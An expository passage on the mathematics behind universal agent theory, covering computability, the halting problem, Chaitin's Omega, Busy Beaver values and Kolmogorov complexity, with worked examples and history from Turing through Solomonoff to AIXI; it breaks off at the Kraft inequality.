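# The mathematics behind universal agent theory: computability, Kolmogorov complexity and Bayesian updating

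## What a universal agent has to do, and the notation for sequences and probabilities

Universal agent theory is the mathematical study of how an agent should predict and act when it knows almost nothing about its environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. The theory ignores limits on memory and computing time to study what an ideal reasoner could learn from its observations. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) describes it as a union of sequential decision theory, Bayesian inference and algorithmic information theory. Algorithmic information theory uses the lengths of computer programs to measure how much information a string of symbols contains.

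### The problem and its three parts

Prediction is the simpler half of the problem. Observations arrive one at a time. Before each new one, the agent has the record so far and nothing else, and it has to commit itself to a forecast. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of someone who takes either an umbrella or sunglasses each day. The umbrella costs 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one; the sunglasses cost 0 and 1. If p is the probability of rain, the umbrella costs 0.1 + 0.2p on average and the sunglasses cost p, so the umbrella is the better choice once p exceeds 1/8. A bare forecast of "sunny" would not settle the matter, because a day with a 20 per cent chance of rain will probably be sunny and still calls for the umbrella. What the agent needs is a probability for each possible next observation. (The arithmetic is this easy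 only because umbrellas do not affect the weather. A chess player's move changes what the player sees next, and minimizing the cost of one step at a time is then no longer good enough.)

The observations alone cannot determine these probabilities. Hutter's slides also contain the puzzle 1, 2, 3, 4, ?. The formula i gives 5 as the fifth number, but i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24 gives the same first four numbers and then 29. More generally, adding c(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)(i − 4) to i leaves the first four numbers unchanged and adds 24c to the fifth, so a suitable c can produce any fifth number.

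An agent that predicts 5 is therefore relying on more than the data. It has a set of hypotheses, which are the rules it is willing to consider, and a weight for each one. It assigned these weights before seeing the numbers, since both formulas fit the first four perfectly and only a prior preference can separate them. To learn, the agent also needs a rule for changing the weights as observations come in. Suppose it gives the linear formula a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After 1, 2, 3, 4 the weights are unchanged, because neither formula has failed, and the agent expects a 5 with probability 0.9. If the next number is 29 instead, the linear formula's weight falls to 0 and the other's rises to 1.

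An agent cannot avoid choosing weights by treating all possibilities alike. Suppose it gives the same weight to every string of 1,001 symbols, each 0 or 1. Exactly two of these strings start with a thousand 1s, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so after seeing a thousand 1s the agent still rates 0 and 1 as equally likely to come next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, find the same assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets. They call the assumption absurd for any real situation. The theorems are sound, but universal agents are designed on the assumption that the world does not look like an average over all data sets. Equal positive weights are also impossible over an infinite list of hypotheses because they add up to infinity, so the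 weights have to shrink somewhere along the list.

Universal agent theory combines three areas of mathematics. Computability theory defines the hypotheses, which are roughly all the sources of observations that a computer program could simulate. Kolmogorov complexity determines their initial weights, and a hypothesis's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that specifies it. Bayesian updating changes the weights as observations arrive. Hutter's slides summarize this as "Ockham + Bayes + Turing", after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher whose name is attached to the preference for simple explanations.

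The usual guarantees for such an agent also require realizability, the assumption that the true source is among the hypotheses with positive weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers this assumption rather weak when the hypotheses include all computable environments, but no amount of data would prove it.

### How the theory came together

The notion of a program goes back to the English mathematician Alan Turing. His *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes a machine with a finite number of internal conditions that moves along a tape, one square at a time, and reads, prints or erases symbols as it goes. A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some such machine can go on printing it for ever. Turing's first example has four internal conditions and prints 010101…, and he showed how to turn its table of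 instructions into a whole number 47 digits long. Every machine has such a number, so one can arrange all computable sequences in a list. He also designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and prints the same sequence as that machine.

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff based a theory of prediction on programs. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts a conversation at the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where artificial intelligence got its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, proposed that every mathematical problem comes down to finding the input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning did not have that form. The discussion ended with McCarthy wondering whether a machine that had produced the beginning would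 give a reasonable continuation if it kept running.

Four years later, in a technical report, Solomonoff proposed a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ for a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, developed the idea into several models, including a Bayesian one that derives probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. According to its abstract, the paper contains few rigorous results. The early formulas also had a problem. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so weights of 2⁻ⁿ add up to 1 for each length and to infinity over all lengths.

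In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity and published it in 1965. He was interested in information and in what makes an individual string random. Gregory Chaitin, whom Gács and Vitányi count as a third inventor, gave a proper definition in a 1969 paper. Solomonoff was earlier than both, but his papers apparently attracted little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, and by then the name "Kolmogorov complexity" was already catching on. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a young mathematician who had heard about Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov, put Solomonoff's universal prior into its cleaner modern form, which avoids the infinite sum.

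All of this work concerned an observer who only watches and does not act. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's induction with decision theory to obtain the agent now called AIXI. He argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and said its major drawback was that no computer can run it. Leike later weakened the optimality claim by proving that an unlucky choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. The framework is still in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on the same foundations to develop a theory of several agents learning about one another, partly in response to AIXI's failures when the agent is part of its environment.

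### Strings and infinite sequences

A string here is a finite sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. A string x is a prefix of y if y begins with x, so 01 is a prefix of 0110. The empty string is a prefix of every string.

| Notation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | the empty string | has length 0 |
| ℓ(x) | the length of x | ℓ(0110) = 4 |
| xy | x followed by y | 01 and 10 give 0110 |
| xₜ | the symbol of x in place t | x₃ = 1 if x = 0110 |
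| x₁…xₜ | the first t symbols of x | x₁…x₃ = 011 if x = 0110 |
| Γₓ | all infinite sequences that begin with x | 010101… belongs to Γ₀₁ |
| log | logarithm to base 2 | log 8 = 3 |
| ln | natural logarithm | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |

The set Γₓ, usually called the cylinder set of x, represents what an agent knows after observing x. The complete sequence lies somewhere in Γₓ, but the agent cannot yet tell where. The next bit rules out either Γₓ₀ or Γₓ₁, the two parts of Γₓ. If we put a binary point in front of an infinite sequence and read it as a number between 0 and 1, then Γ₀₁ is the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, and each further bit halves the interval.

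Base-2 logarithms suit the subject because they turn a probability into a length in bits, as in −log 2⁻ⁿ = n. Natural logarithms make some proofs simpler. Multiplying log a by ln 2, about 0.693, gives ln a.

### Measures and conditional probabilities

A complete hypothesis about where a sequence comes from is a measure, which is a function μ that gives each string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. It has to satisfy two equations:

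μ(ε) = 1

μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1) for every string x

The first equation holds because every sequence begins with the empty string ε. The second holds because a sequence that begins with x must continue with either 0 or 1. Applying the second equation repeatedly, starting from ε, shows that the probabilities of all 2ⁿ strings of length n add up to 1. But strings of different lengths, such as 0, 00 and 000, can begin the same sequence. Every sequence that begins with 000 also begins with 00 and with 0, so μ(0) ≥ μ(00) ≥ μ(000).

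By a standard theorem of measure theory, the probabilities of finite strings determine the probability of every event about an infinite sequence that one can build from cylinder sets by countable unions and complements. This covers everything the theory needs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) contains the same two equations and then relaxes them to inequalities, as Solomonoff's universal prior requires.

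Once the agent has seen x, the probability that y comes next is the ratio

μ(y|x) = μ(xy)/μ(x), provided that μ(x) > 0.

Multiplying these ratios one bit at a time recovers the probability of the whole string:

μ(x₁…xₙ) = μ(x₁) · μ(x₂|x₁) · … · μ(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Conversely, if a procedure gives probabilities for 0 and 1 that add up to 1 after every possible record, multiplying those probabilities along each string gives a measure. A method of prediction and a measure on sequences therefore describe the same object, so the theory can treat a forecaster and a hypothesis about nature with the same mathematics.

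The simplest example is the uniform measure λ, which describes a fair coin, so λ(x) = 2⁻ⁿ for every string x of length n. In the picture of intervals, λ(x) is the length of the interval for Γₓ. For a biased coin that shows 1 with probability θ, a string of n bits with k ones has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With θ = 0.7, the string 1101 has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1029, compared with 0.0625 under the uniform measure. Both equations hold for this coin. Appending a 1 multiplies the probability by 0.7 and appending a 0 multiplies it by 0.3, so the probabilities of the two longer strings add up to the original value. A deterministic rule is also a measure. It gives probability 1 to every prefix of one sequence and 0 to all other strings.

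Under either coin's measure, the conditional probability that the next bit is 1 does not depend on the record. Under the biased measure, it is 0.7 even after a thousand 0s. A weighted average of several coin measures gives a forecast that changes with the record, and Bayesian prediction consists of working with such averages.

An event happens with probability 1 under μ if the set of sequences on which it fails has probability 0. Such sequences can still exist. For example, a fair coin could land on 1 forever, but this has probability 0 because the probability of n ones in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The expectation of a quantity is its average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the expected number of ones in three tosses of the 0.7 coin is 2.1.

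### Why bits are enough

Restricting attention to bits loses almost no generality, since whatever a computer can store is already a string of bits. For example, five bits are enough to encode each of the 26 letters of English, because there are 2⁵ = 32 strings of five bits. To predict a letter, the agent predicts its five bits in succession and multiplies their conditional probabilities. The restriction excludes measurements with infinitely many decimal places, but no instrument produces them.

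Many problems that do not look like sequence prediction also reduce to it. Rathmanner and Hutter reduce classification to sequence prediction by writing the items x₁, x₂, … and their correct labels c₁, c₂, … as one long sequence x₁c₁x₂c₂…xₙcₙxₙ₊₁, in which the label of the new item xₙ₊₁ comes next. A spam filter, for example, would read emails and verdicts in alternation. Regression, the estimation of a function from examples, works the same way, with function values in place of labels. However, an agent that predicts the whole sequence has to assign probabilities to the emails as well as the verdicts, and emails are much harder to predict. Actions and rewards can also be written as bits, but the agent then chooses some of the bits itself.

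## Computable functions, the halting problem and approximation from below

A universal agent's hypotheses come from programs, so the theory needs an exact definition of a program. Every suitable definition includes some programs that run forever, and no method can identify all of them in advance. The agent therefore has to work with quantities that it can approximate but not calculate exactly.

### Turing machines and their numbers

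A table controls the head of a Turing machine as it moves along the tape. For each combination of internal state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move by one square, and the next state. This machine has two states, A and B:

| State | If the square contains 0 | If the square contains 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
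| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

If it starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it halts after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape. If we replace "halt" in the last entry with "go to A", the machine runs forever, because from the sixth step on it moves back and forth between the same two squares.

To compute a function, a Turing machine starts with an input x on its tape, and if it halts, whatever is then on the tape is its output. This is more convenient for functions than Turing's original convention, in which machines were supposed to keep printing digits forever.

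To turn a table into a number, Turing wrote state i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol j as D followed by j copies of C. With a blank as symbol 0 and the digit 0 as symbol 1, the instruction "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. He then replaced each letter with a digit (A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, R with 5), which gives 313325311. A 7 separates one instruction from the next. The table is easy to recover from the digits, so two different tables never share a number. A machine can have many numbers, because adding an instruction it never uses changes its number but not its behaviour. Many numbers do not describe a table, but we can assign them to a machine that halts immediately, so that every whole number is the number of some machine.

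The universal machine has a fixed table and simulates another machine by writing that machine's entire situation (the tape, the position of the head and the state) as a line of text. It then searches the other machine's description, at the start of its own tape, for the instruction that applies, writes the resulting situation as a new line, and repeats. These steps only require comparing and copying symbols. From here on, "program i" means the machine with number i, and φᵢ(x) is its output on input x. The universal machine computes φᵢ(x) when it receives i and x.

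### The Church-Turing thesis and the physical world

Alonzo Church and Turing independently proposed in the mid-1930s that Turing machines can calculate anything one can calculate by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states this as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning one that follows a finite list of clear instructions. The thesis has no proof because the notion of an effective computation is informal.

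Turing argued for the Church–Turing thesis by analysing a person who calculates on squared paper. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once and distinguish only finitely many symbols. Turing also assumed finitely many states of mind, because among infinitely many some would be too similar to distinguish. Given these limits, a machine can reproduce each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* adds that nobody has found a counterexample, and that several seemingly very different definitions of computability, including Church's and Gödel's, give the same class of functions.

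Whether nature is computable is a separate question. The same article considers a radioactive sample and writes down 1 for each interval in which at least one atom decays and 0 for each interval in which none does. If decay is truly random, the resulting infinite sequence is uncomputable with probability 1, since there are only countably many programs and uncountably many sequences. This leaves the Church-Turing thesis intact, because nobody can use the sample to calculate the values of a function of their choice. (A physical quantity whose decimal places encoded the answers to an unsolvable problem would be more of a threat, but reading them would take measurements of unlimited precision.)

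A universal agent's hypotheses can include random decay, because they are measures, and a measure can be computable even when the sequences it produces are not. For example, the uniform measure is trivial to compute, although a fair coin almost surely produces an uncomputable sequence. A coin that shows 1 with an uncomputable probability θ would be outside the class of computable measures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that calling a predictor universal because it succeeds on all computable measures amounts to assuming that nature only generates data computably, and he finds this assumption hard to evaluate.

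### Total and partial functions

A program that receives a whole number x and tries y = 0, 1, 2, … until y² = x outputs 3 on input 9 but never halts on input 10. The function it computes is partial, meaning it has no value for some inputs, whereas a total function has a value for every input. This program is easy to fix, because stopping as soon as y² exceeds x would make it halt on every input.

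Other searches have no known stopping point. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with only 25 states that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Determining whether this machine halts would therefore settle the conjecture.

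### Why no program can decide halting

Suppose there were a program H that always halts and, given i and x, outputs 1 if program i halts on input x and 0 if it does not. This assumption leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Write a program D that, on input x, runs H on the pair (x, x). This determines whether program x halts when its input is its own number.
2. Make D do the opposite. If H outputs 1, D enters an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D halts.
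3. D is a program, so it has a number d. Run D on input d.
4. If D halts on d, then H outputs 1 for (d, d), and D enters the endless loop. If D does not halt on d, then H outputs 0, and D halts.

Both cases are impossible, so H does not exist.

Turing's proof concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine prints digits forever. He worried that a bare contradiction might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he showed how to turn any supposed test for printing forever into a machine about which the test is wrong. This machine applies the test to the numbers 1, 2, 3, … in turn. When the test accepts its nth machine, Turing's machine calculates the nth digit that the accepted machine prints, and prints it too. Eventually it reaches its own number. If the test accepts this number, the machine has to calculate the digit it is about to print, which requires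 calculating the same digit again, so it never prints anything more. If the test rejects the number, the machine moves on to the next one and does print forever.

The proof shows that no single program can decide correctly in every case whether a program halts on its input. For any particular program and input, either "print 1" or "print 0" outputs the correct answer, but we may not know which. The problem remains undecidable even if every machine starts on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing x on the tape and then behave like program i.

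We can prove that a program halts by running it until it stops, but proving that it never halts requires an argument about the program, because running it can't establish this.

### Why no program can list the total functions

It would be convenient to throw away the partial functions and keep only the total ones. There are countably many total computable functions, so a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of them exists in the mathematical sense. Suppose a program could produce it. More precisely, suppose some program computes f(i, x) = fᵢ(x) for every i and x. Define

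g(x) = f(x, x) + 1.

If the list started with the functions 5, x and x², the calculation would look like this:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₀(x) = 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| f₁(x) = x | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| f₂(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| g(x) | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The function g is total and computable, so it should be on the list as fₖ for some k. But then g(k) = fₖ(k), while the definition of g gives g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1. Adding g to the list would not help, because the same construction produces another function missing from the longer list.

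The partial computable functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … do have a computable list, since every whole number is the number of a program and the universal machine can run them all. The same construction now gives

r(x) = φₓ(x) + 1.

This function is computable, so it has a number e. Putting x = e gives φₑ(e) = φₑ(e) + 1, which no number satisfies. For total functions this was a contradiction, but here, as Sterkenburg explains, φₑ(e) may have no value. Program e on input e starts by running program e on input e, which starts the same way, so it never reaches the step of adding 1.

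We also can't extend r to a total computable function, as we did with the search for square roots. Suppose a total computable function φₖ agreed with r wherever r has a value. Since φₖ is total, φₖ(k) has a value, so r(k) = φₖ(k) + 1 has one too, and the two functions disagree at k.

Hypotheses about sequences run into the same obstacle. Suppose a program could list all the computable measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …. We could then build a sequence one bit at a time, choosing the nth bit so that μₙ gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2/3. Such a bit always exists, because the probabilities of the two options add up to at most 1, so at least one is 1/2 or less. We can find an option below 2/3 by approximating both probabilities closely enough. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 is computable but differs from every μₙ, so the list cannot be complete.

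A learner therefore cannot first remove the hypotheses that never finish and then apply Bayesian updating to the rest. It could limit itself to programs that are guaranteed to finish, such as those with a fixed time limit, but it would lose some computable hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior instead keeps every program and counts only the output it has produced so far.

### Dovetailing

To keep every program, the learner needs a way to run infinitely many at once. Running them one after another fails at the first program that never halts. Dovetailing avoids this by working in rounds, with programs 1 to n each run for n steps in round n. If program i halts after s steps, the procedure detects this in round i or round s, whichever is later. For example, it detects a halt after 50 steps by program 3 in round 50, and a halt after 5 steps by program 80 in round 80, when that program first runs.

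The method repeats a lot of work, but this does not matter in a theory that ignores computing time. Every halting program eventually appears on the list, and no other program does. The set of halting programs, called the halting set, is therefore listable, though it is not decidable. If a program is not yet on the list, we cannot tell from that whether it will appear later.

### Four degrees of computability

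For real-valued functions, such as probabilities, "computable" has to mean computable to any desired accuracy. Several weaker properties are also useful. In the examples below, h(i) is 1 if program i halts and 0 otherwise.

| Property of f | What a program can produce | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computable | a value within 2⁻ᵏ of f(x), for any chosen k | the probability of a string under a coin with θ = 0.7 |
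| Lower semicomputable | values that only rise towards f(x) | h(i) |
| Upper semicomputable | values that only fall towards f(x) | 1 − h(i) |
| Limit computable | values that converge to f(x) but may move up and down | h(i) − h(j) |

An algorithm can approximate h(i) from below by starting with 0, running program i, and changing the value to 1 if the program halts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is upper semicomputable because a search can find shorter and shorter programs for the string, though it may be unable to rule out an even shorter one.

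A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable. We can run the two approximations side by side until they differ by less than 2⁻ᵏ, and the true value lies between them. So h is not upper semicomputable, since otherwise we could decide halting. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare a program for a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has.

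These properties belong to the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by the number of alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" in front of a test that a program can carry out. Program i halts if there is a number t such that it halts within t steps, so this property is Σ₁, with a single "there is". The opposite claim, that for every t the program is still running after t steps, is Π₁. A question that one can write in both forms is decidable and belongs to Δ₁.

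With two layers of quantifiers, Σ₂ questions start with "there is" and Π₂ questions with "for every". Whether program i computes a total function is a Π₂ question, because it means that for every x there is a t such that the program halts on x within t steps. Questions that can be written in both forms make up Δ₂. A program can answer these in the limit, which means its guesses change only finitely many times and end at the correct answer.

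Leike and Hutter place a real-valued function f in the hierarchy by considering the question of whether f(x) > q for a rational number q. If f is lower semicomputable, this is a Σ₁ question, because the answer is yes exactly when the rising approximation exceeds q at some stage. Limit-computable functions belong to Δ₂, the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approximate. Approximating functions at higher levels requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting.

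Deciding which programs are total, meaning that they halt on every input, is one of these harder problems. Suppose a program could make a series of guesses about each program i, 1 for "total" and 0 for "not total", and always settle on the right answer. We could then write a program e that, on input n, goes through the guesses about e from the nth onwards and halts when it finds a 0. (The recursion theorem allows a program to use its own number in this way.) If the guesses settle on 1, e finds no 0 on large inputs, so it doesn't halt on them and is not total. If they settle on 0, e always finds one and is total. A computable learner that keeps revising its list of total programs will therefore never settle on the right answer for some programs.

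### Chaitin's halting probability

Gregory Chaitin found a way to encode the entire halting set in one real number, called Ω. Take a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, and let a fair coin supply the bits. The machine's programs are prefix-free, which means that none of them is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. The chance that the coin produces a particular program p is 2 to the power −ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the length of p. Ω is the probability that the machine halts:

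Ω = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that halt.

The sum cannot exceed 1 because no program is a prefix of another, so the cylinder sets Γₚ do not overlap. Ω depends on the choice of universal machine.

Suppose, for example, that a machine has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. Program 0 halts after 3 steps, 110 halts after 1,000 steps, and the other two never halt, so Ω = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Dovetailing gives a lower bound that starts at 0, rises to 1/2 in round 3 and reaches 5/8 in round 1,000. After round 999, someone who did not know whether the other three programs halt could conclude only that Ω is between 1/2 and 1.

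For a universal machine, Ω is lower semicomputable by the same method, but it is not computable. Suppose a program could supply, for any n, a number a with a < Ω < a + 2⁻ⁿ. We could dovetail until the combined weight of the halted programs exceeded a, which must happen because the total rises towards Ω. If a program of at most n bits were still running then and later halted, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the total and push it above Ω, which is impossible. So any such program still running would never halt, and we would have decided halting for every program of at most n bits.

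In the toy example, take n = 3 and a = 0.55. The total first exceeds 0.55 in round 1,000, when it reaches 0.625. If program 10 or 111 also halted, the total would rise to at least 0.75, but Ω is below 0.675, so neither program ever halts. For a suitable universal machine, a few hundred digits of the true Ω would settle Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, though the computation would take unimaginably long.

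### The Busy Beaver function and the missing error bound

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function S(n), the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a tape full of 0s. S(2) is 6, so no halting two-state machine runs longer than the one at the start of this section. The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. A program that computed S could decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts. Any larger number would also work, so no computable function is at least as large as S(n) for every n. A program can still approximate S(n) from below by dovetailing all n-state machines and recording the longest run among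 those that have halted so far.

This is why approximations of this kind have no computable error bound. For the halting set, such a bound would give, for each n, a number of steps after which no more n-state machines halt. The slowest n-state machine that halts takes S(n) steps, so these numbers would form a computable upper bound on S, and none exists.

Determining even a single value, S(5), took a lot of work. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. Blanchard and colleagues have now proved it using Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The table of a five-state machine has ten entries with 21 options each, so there are 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this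 to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant machines, and their proof establishes whether each remaining machine halts.

They usually proved that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes every one the machine can reach from its start and none in which it halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves irregularly for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an infinite loop, so simulation alone would not have revealed the pattern. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on this research, reports that contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof checker, on 25 July 2026, and that Marcelo Fornet did much of the translation using the AI model Claude. The translation mainly guards against errors in the Coq software, since the argument is the same.

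The record for six states is too large for ordinary notation. The expression 10↑↑n stands for a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current lower bound as

S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

The expression is evaluated from right to left. A tower of between eight and nine tens gives the height of a second tower, and its value gives the height of a third. A contributor known as mxdys found the machine responsible in June 2025. On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent ones once. Determining S(6) would require settling whether a machine called Antihydra halts, which depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeating a simple arithmetical rule. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it.

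The two records show that when an approximation from below stops rising, even for years, one cannot tell from the pause whether it has reached the exact value. In 2021 the five-state record had stood for 32 years and the six-state record, about 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴, for 11. The five-state record was already the exact value, but the six-state record was broken in May 2022, and by the end of that month the new lower bound was an exponential tower of more than fifteen tens.

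Blanchard and colleagues cite a larger machine, with 748 states, that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It therefore cannot prove the value of S(748), since this would establish whether the machine halts.

### Ratios of approximations

Bayesian prediction uses the conditional probabilities μ(xy)/μ(x). If we can only approximate μ(xy) and μ(x) from below, their ratio can rise or fall as the approximations improve. Suppose the approximation to μ(xy) is 0.1 and the approximation to μ(x) is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.5. If the approximation to μ(x) rises to 0.4, the ratio drops to 0.25. If the approximation to μ(xy) then rises to 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.75. The ratio still converges as long as μ(x) is positive, so it is limit computable.

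An example with the halting function h shows that there may be no better method. Consider the ratio

(1 + h(i)) / (1 + h(j)).

Let h(i) be 1 if program i halts and 0 if it never halts. Both 1 + h(i) and 1 + h(j) are lower semicomputable, but their ratio, (1 + h(i))/(1 + h(j)), is neither upper nor lower semicomputable. If program j is known never to halt, the ratio equals 1 + h(i). An approximation from above would eventually fall below 2 whenever program i never halts, which would confirm that it never halts. Dovetailing already confirms when a program halts, so we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible. If program i is instead known never to halt, the ratio is 1 if program j never halts and 1/2 if it halts. An approximation from below would eventually rise above 1/2 whenever program j never halts, and we could again decide the halting problem.

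Measures in the strict sense avoid this difficulty because any that are lower semicomputable are also computable. The true probabilities of the 2ⁿ strings of length n add up to exactly 1, so we can improve the lower approximations for all of them until their total exceeds 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Each is then within 2⁻ᵏ of its true value. The conditional probabilities are also computable wherever μ(x) is positive. Solomonoff's prior has no such known total, because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more. The probabilities of the longer strings therefore add up to less than 1, and no program can calculate the shortfall to arbitrary accuracy. The prior's conditional probabilities are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter list them as neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

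## Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program

A universal agent weights its hypotheses by their Kolmogorov complexity. This measure treats a program as a description of its output, so the complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. An exact definition must specify which machine runs the program and how the machine determines where the program ends.

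### Plain complexity and the invariance theorem

A zip file is often much shorter than the original, yet a decompression program can recover every bit of the original from it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, starts from this example but keeps only the decompressor, because the definition depends on how to read a description and not on how to find one. Let T be a machine that reads one string and may print another. The complexity of x relative to T is the length of the shortest input that makes T print x:

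C_T(x) = min {ℓ(p) : T(p) = x}

If no input makes T print x, C_T(x) is infinite. If T copies its input, C_T(x) is ℓ(x). If T reads a number and prints that many zeros, strings of zeros have very short descriptions and other strings have none.

No machine has the shortest descriptions for all strings at once, but a universal machine comes within a constant of every other machine. This is the invariance theorem. For a suitable universal machine U, every machine T has a constant c such that

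C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + c for every string x.

To prove it, let U read its input in two parts: a program v for T, written so that U can detect where it ends, followed by an input p for T. U then simulates T on p, so U(vp) = T(p). If p is the shortest description of x for T, then vp is a description of x for U that is only ℓ(v) bits longer, and ℓ(v) does not depend on x. Shen compares vp to a self-extracting archive, which contains the decompression program along with the data.

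The universal machine must be "suitable" because a machine that required every bit of p to be written twice could still simulate all others, but its descriptions would be twice as long, and no constant would bound the difference. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore builds the form vp into the definition of a universal machine. The thesis also contains proofs, verified with the proof checker HOL4, of the invariance theorem and several other results from this section.

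From here on, U is a fixed universal machine, C(x) means C_U(x), the plain complexity of x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the strings in the formula but may differ between formulas. Choosing another suitable universal machine changes C(x) by at most a constant, since each machine can simulate the other. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of Lisp and Java, where the constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. Hutter suggests calling a programming system natural if its interpreter takes less than about 100,000 bits on an agreed reference machine. A constant of that size is negligible for a string of a billion bits but too large to constrain the complexity of a 1,000-bit string. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

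### Most strings have no short description

There are 2ⁿ strings of length n. The number of programs at least 10 bits shorter is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings of length n can be printed by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. For 20 bits, the proportion is under 1 in 524,288. These figures hold for every length and every machine. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of each length is incompressible, meaning its complexity is at least its length.

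Shen asks why nobody should buy a program advertised as compressing every sufficiently long file to at most 90 per cent of its size. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files of 1,000 bits and fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ strings of at most 900 bits, so the program would have to compress many different files to the same string.

The existence of incompressible strings also helps prove theorems. Shen uses it to show that there are infinitely many primes. If there were only k primes, every number N would be a product of powers of these primes, with exponents no larger than log N. Listing the exponents would take about k log log N bits. But N can be any string of about log N bits, which for large N is far more than k log log N. Even incompressible strings would then have short descriptions, which is a contradiction.

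### Prefix-free programs and the Kraft inequality

The weights in Solomonoff's first formulas added up to infinity, and so do weights of 2^(−C(x)). A program can simply copy its input, so C(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + c for some constant c. The 2ⁿ strings of each length n therefore have a total weight of at least 2⁻ᶜ, which makes the sum over all lengths infinite.

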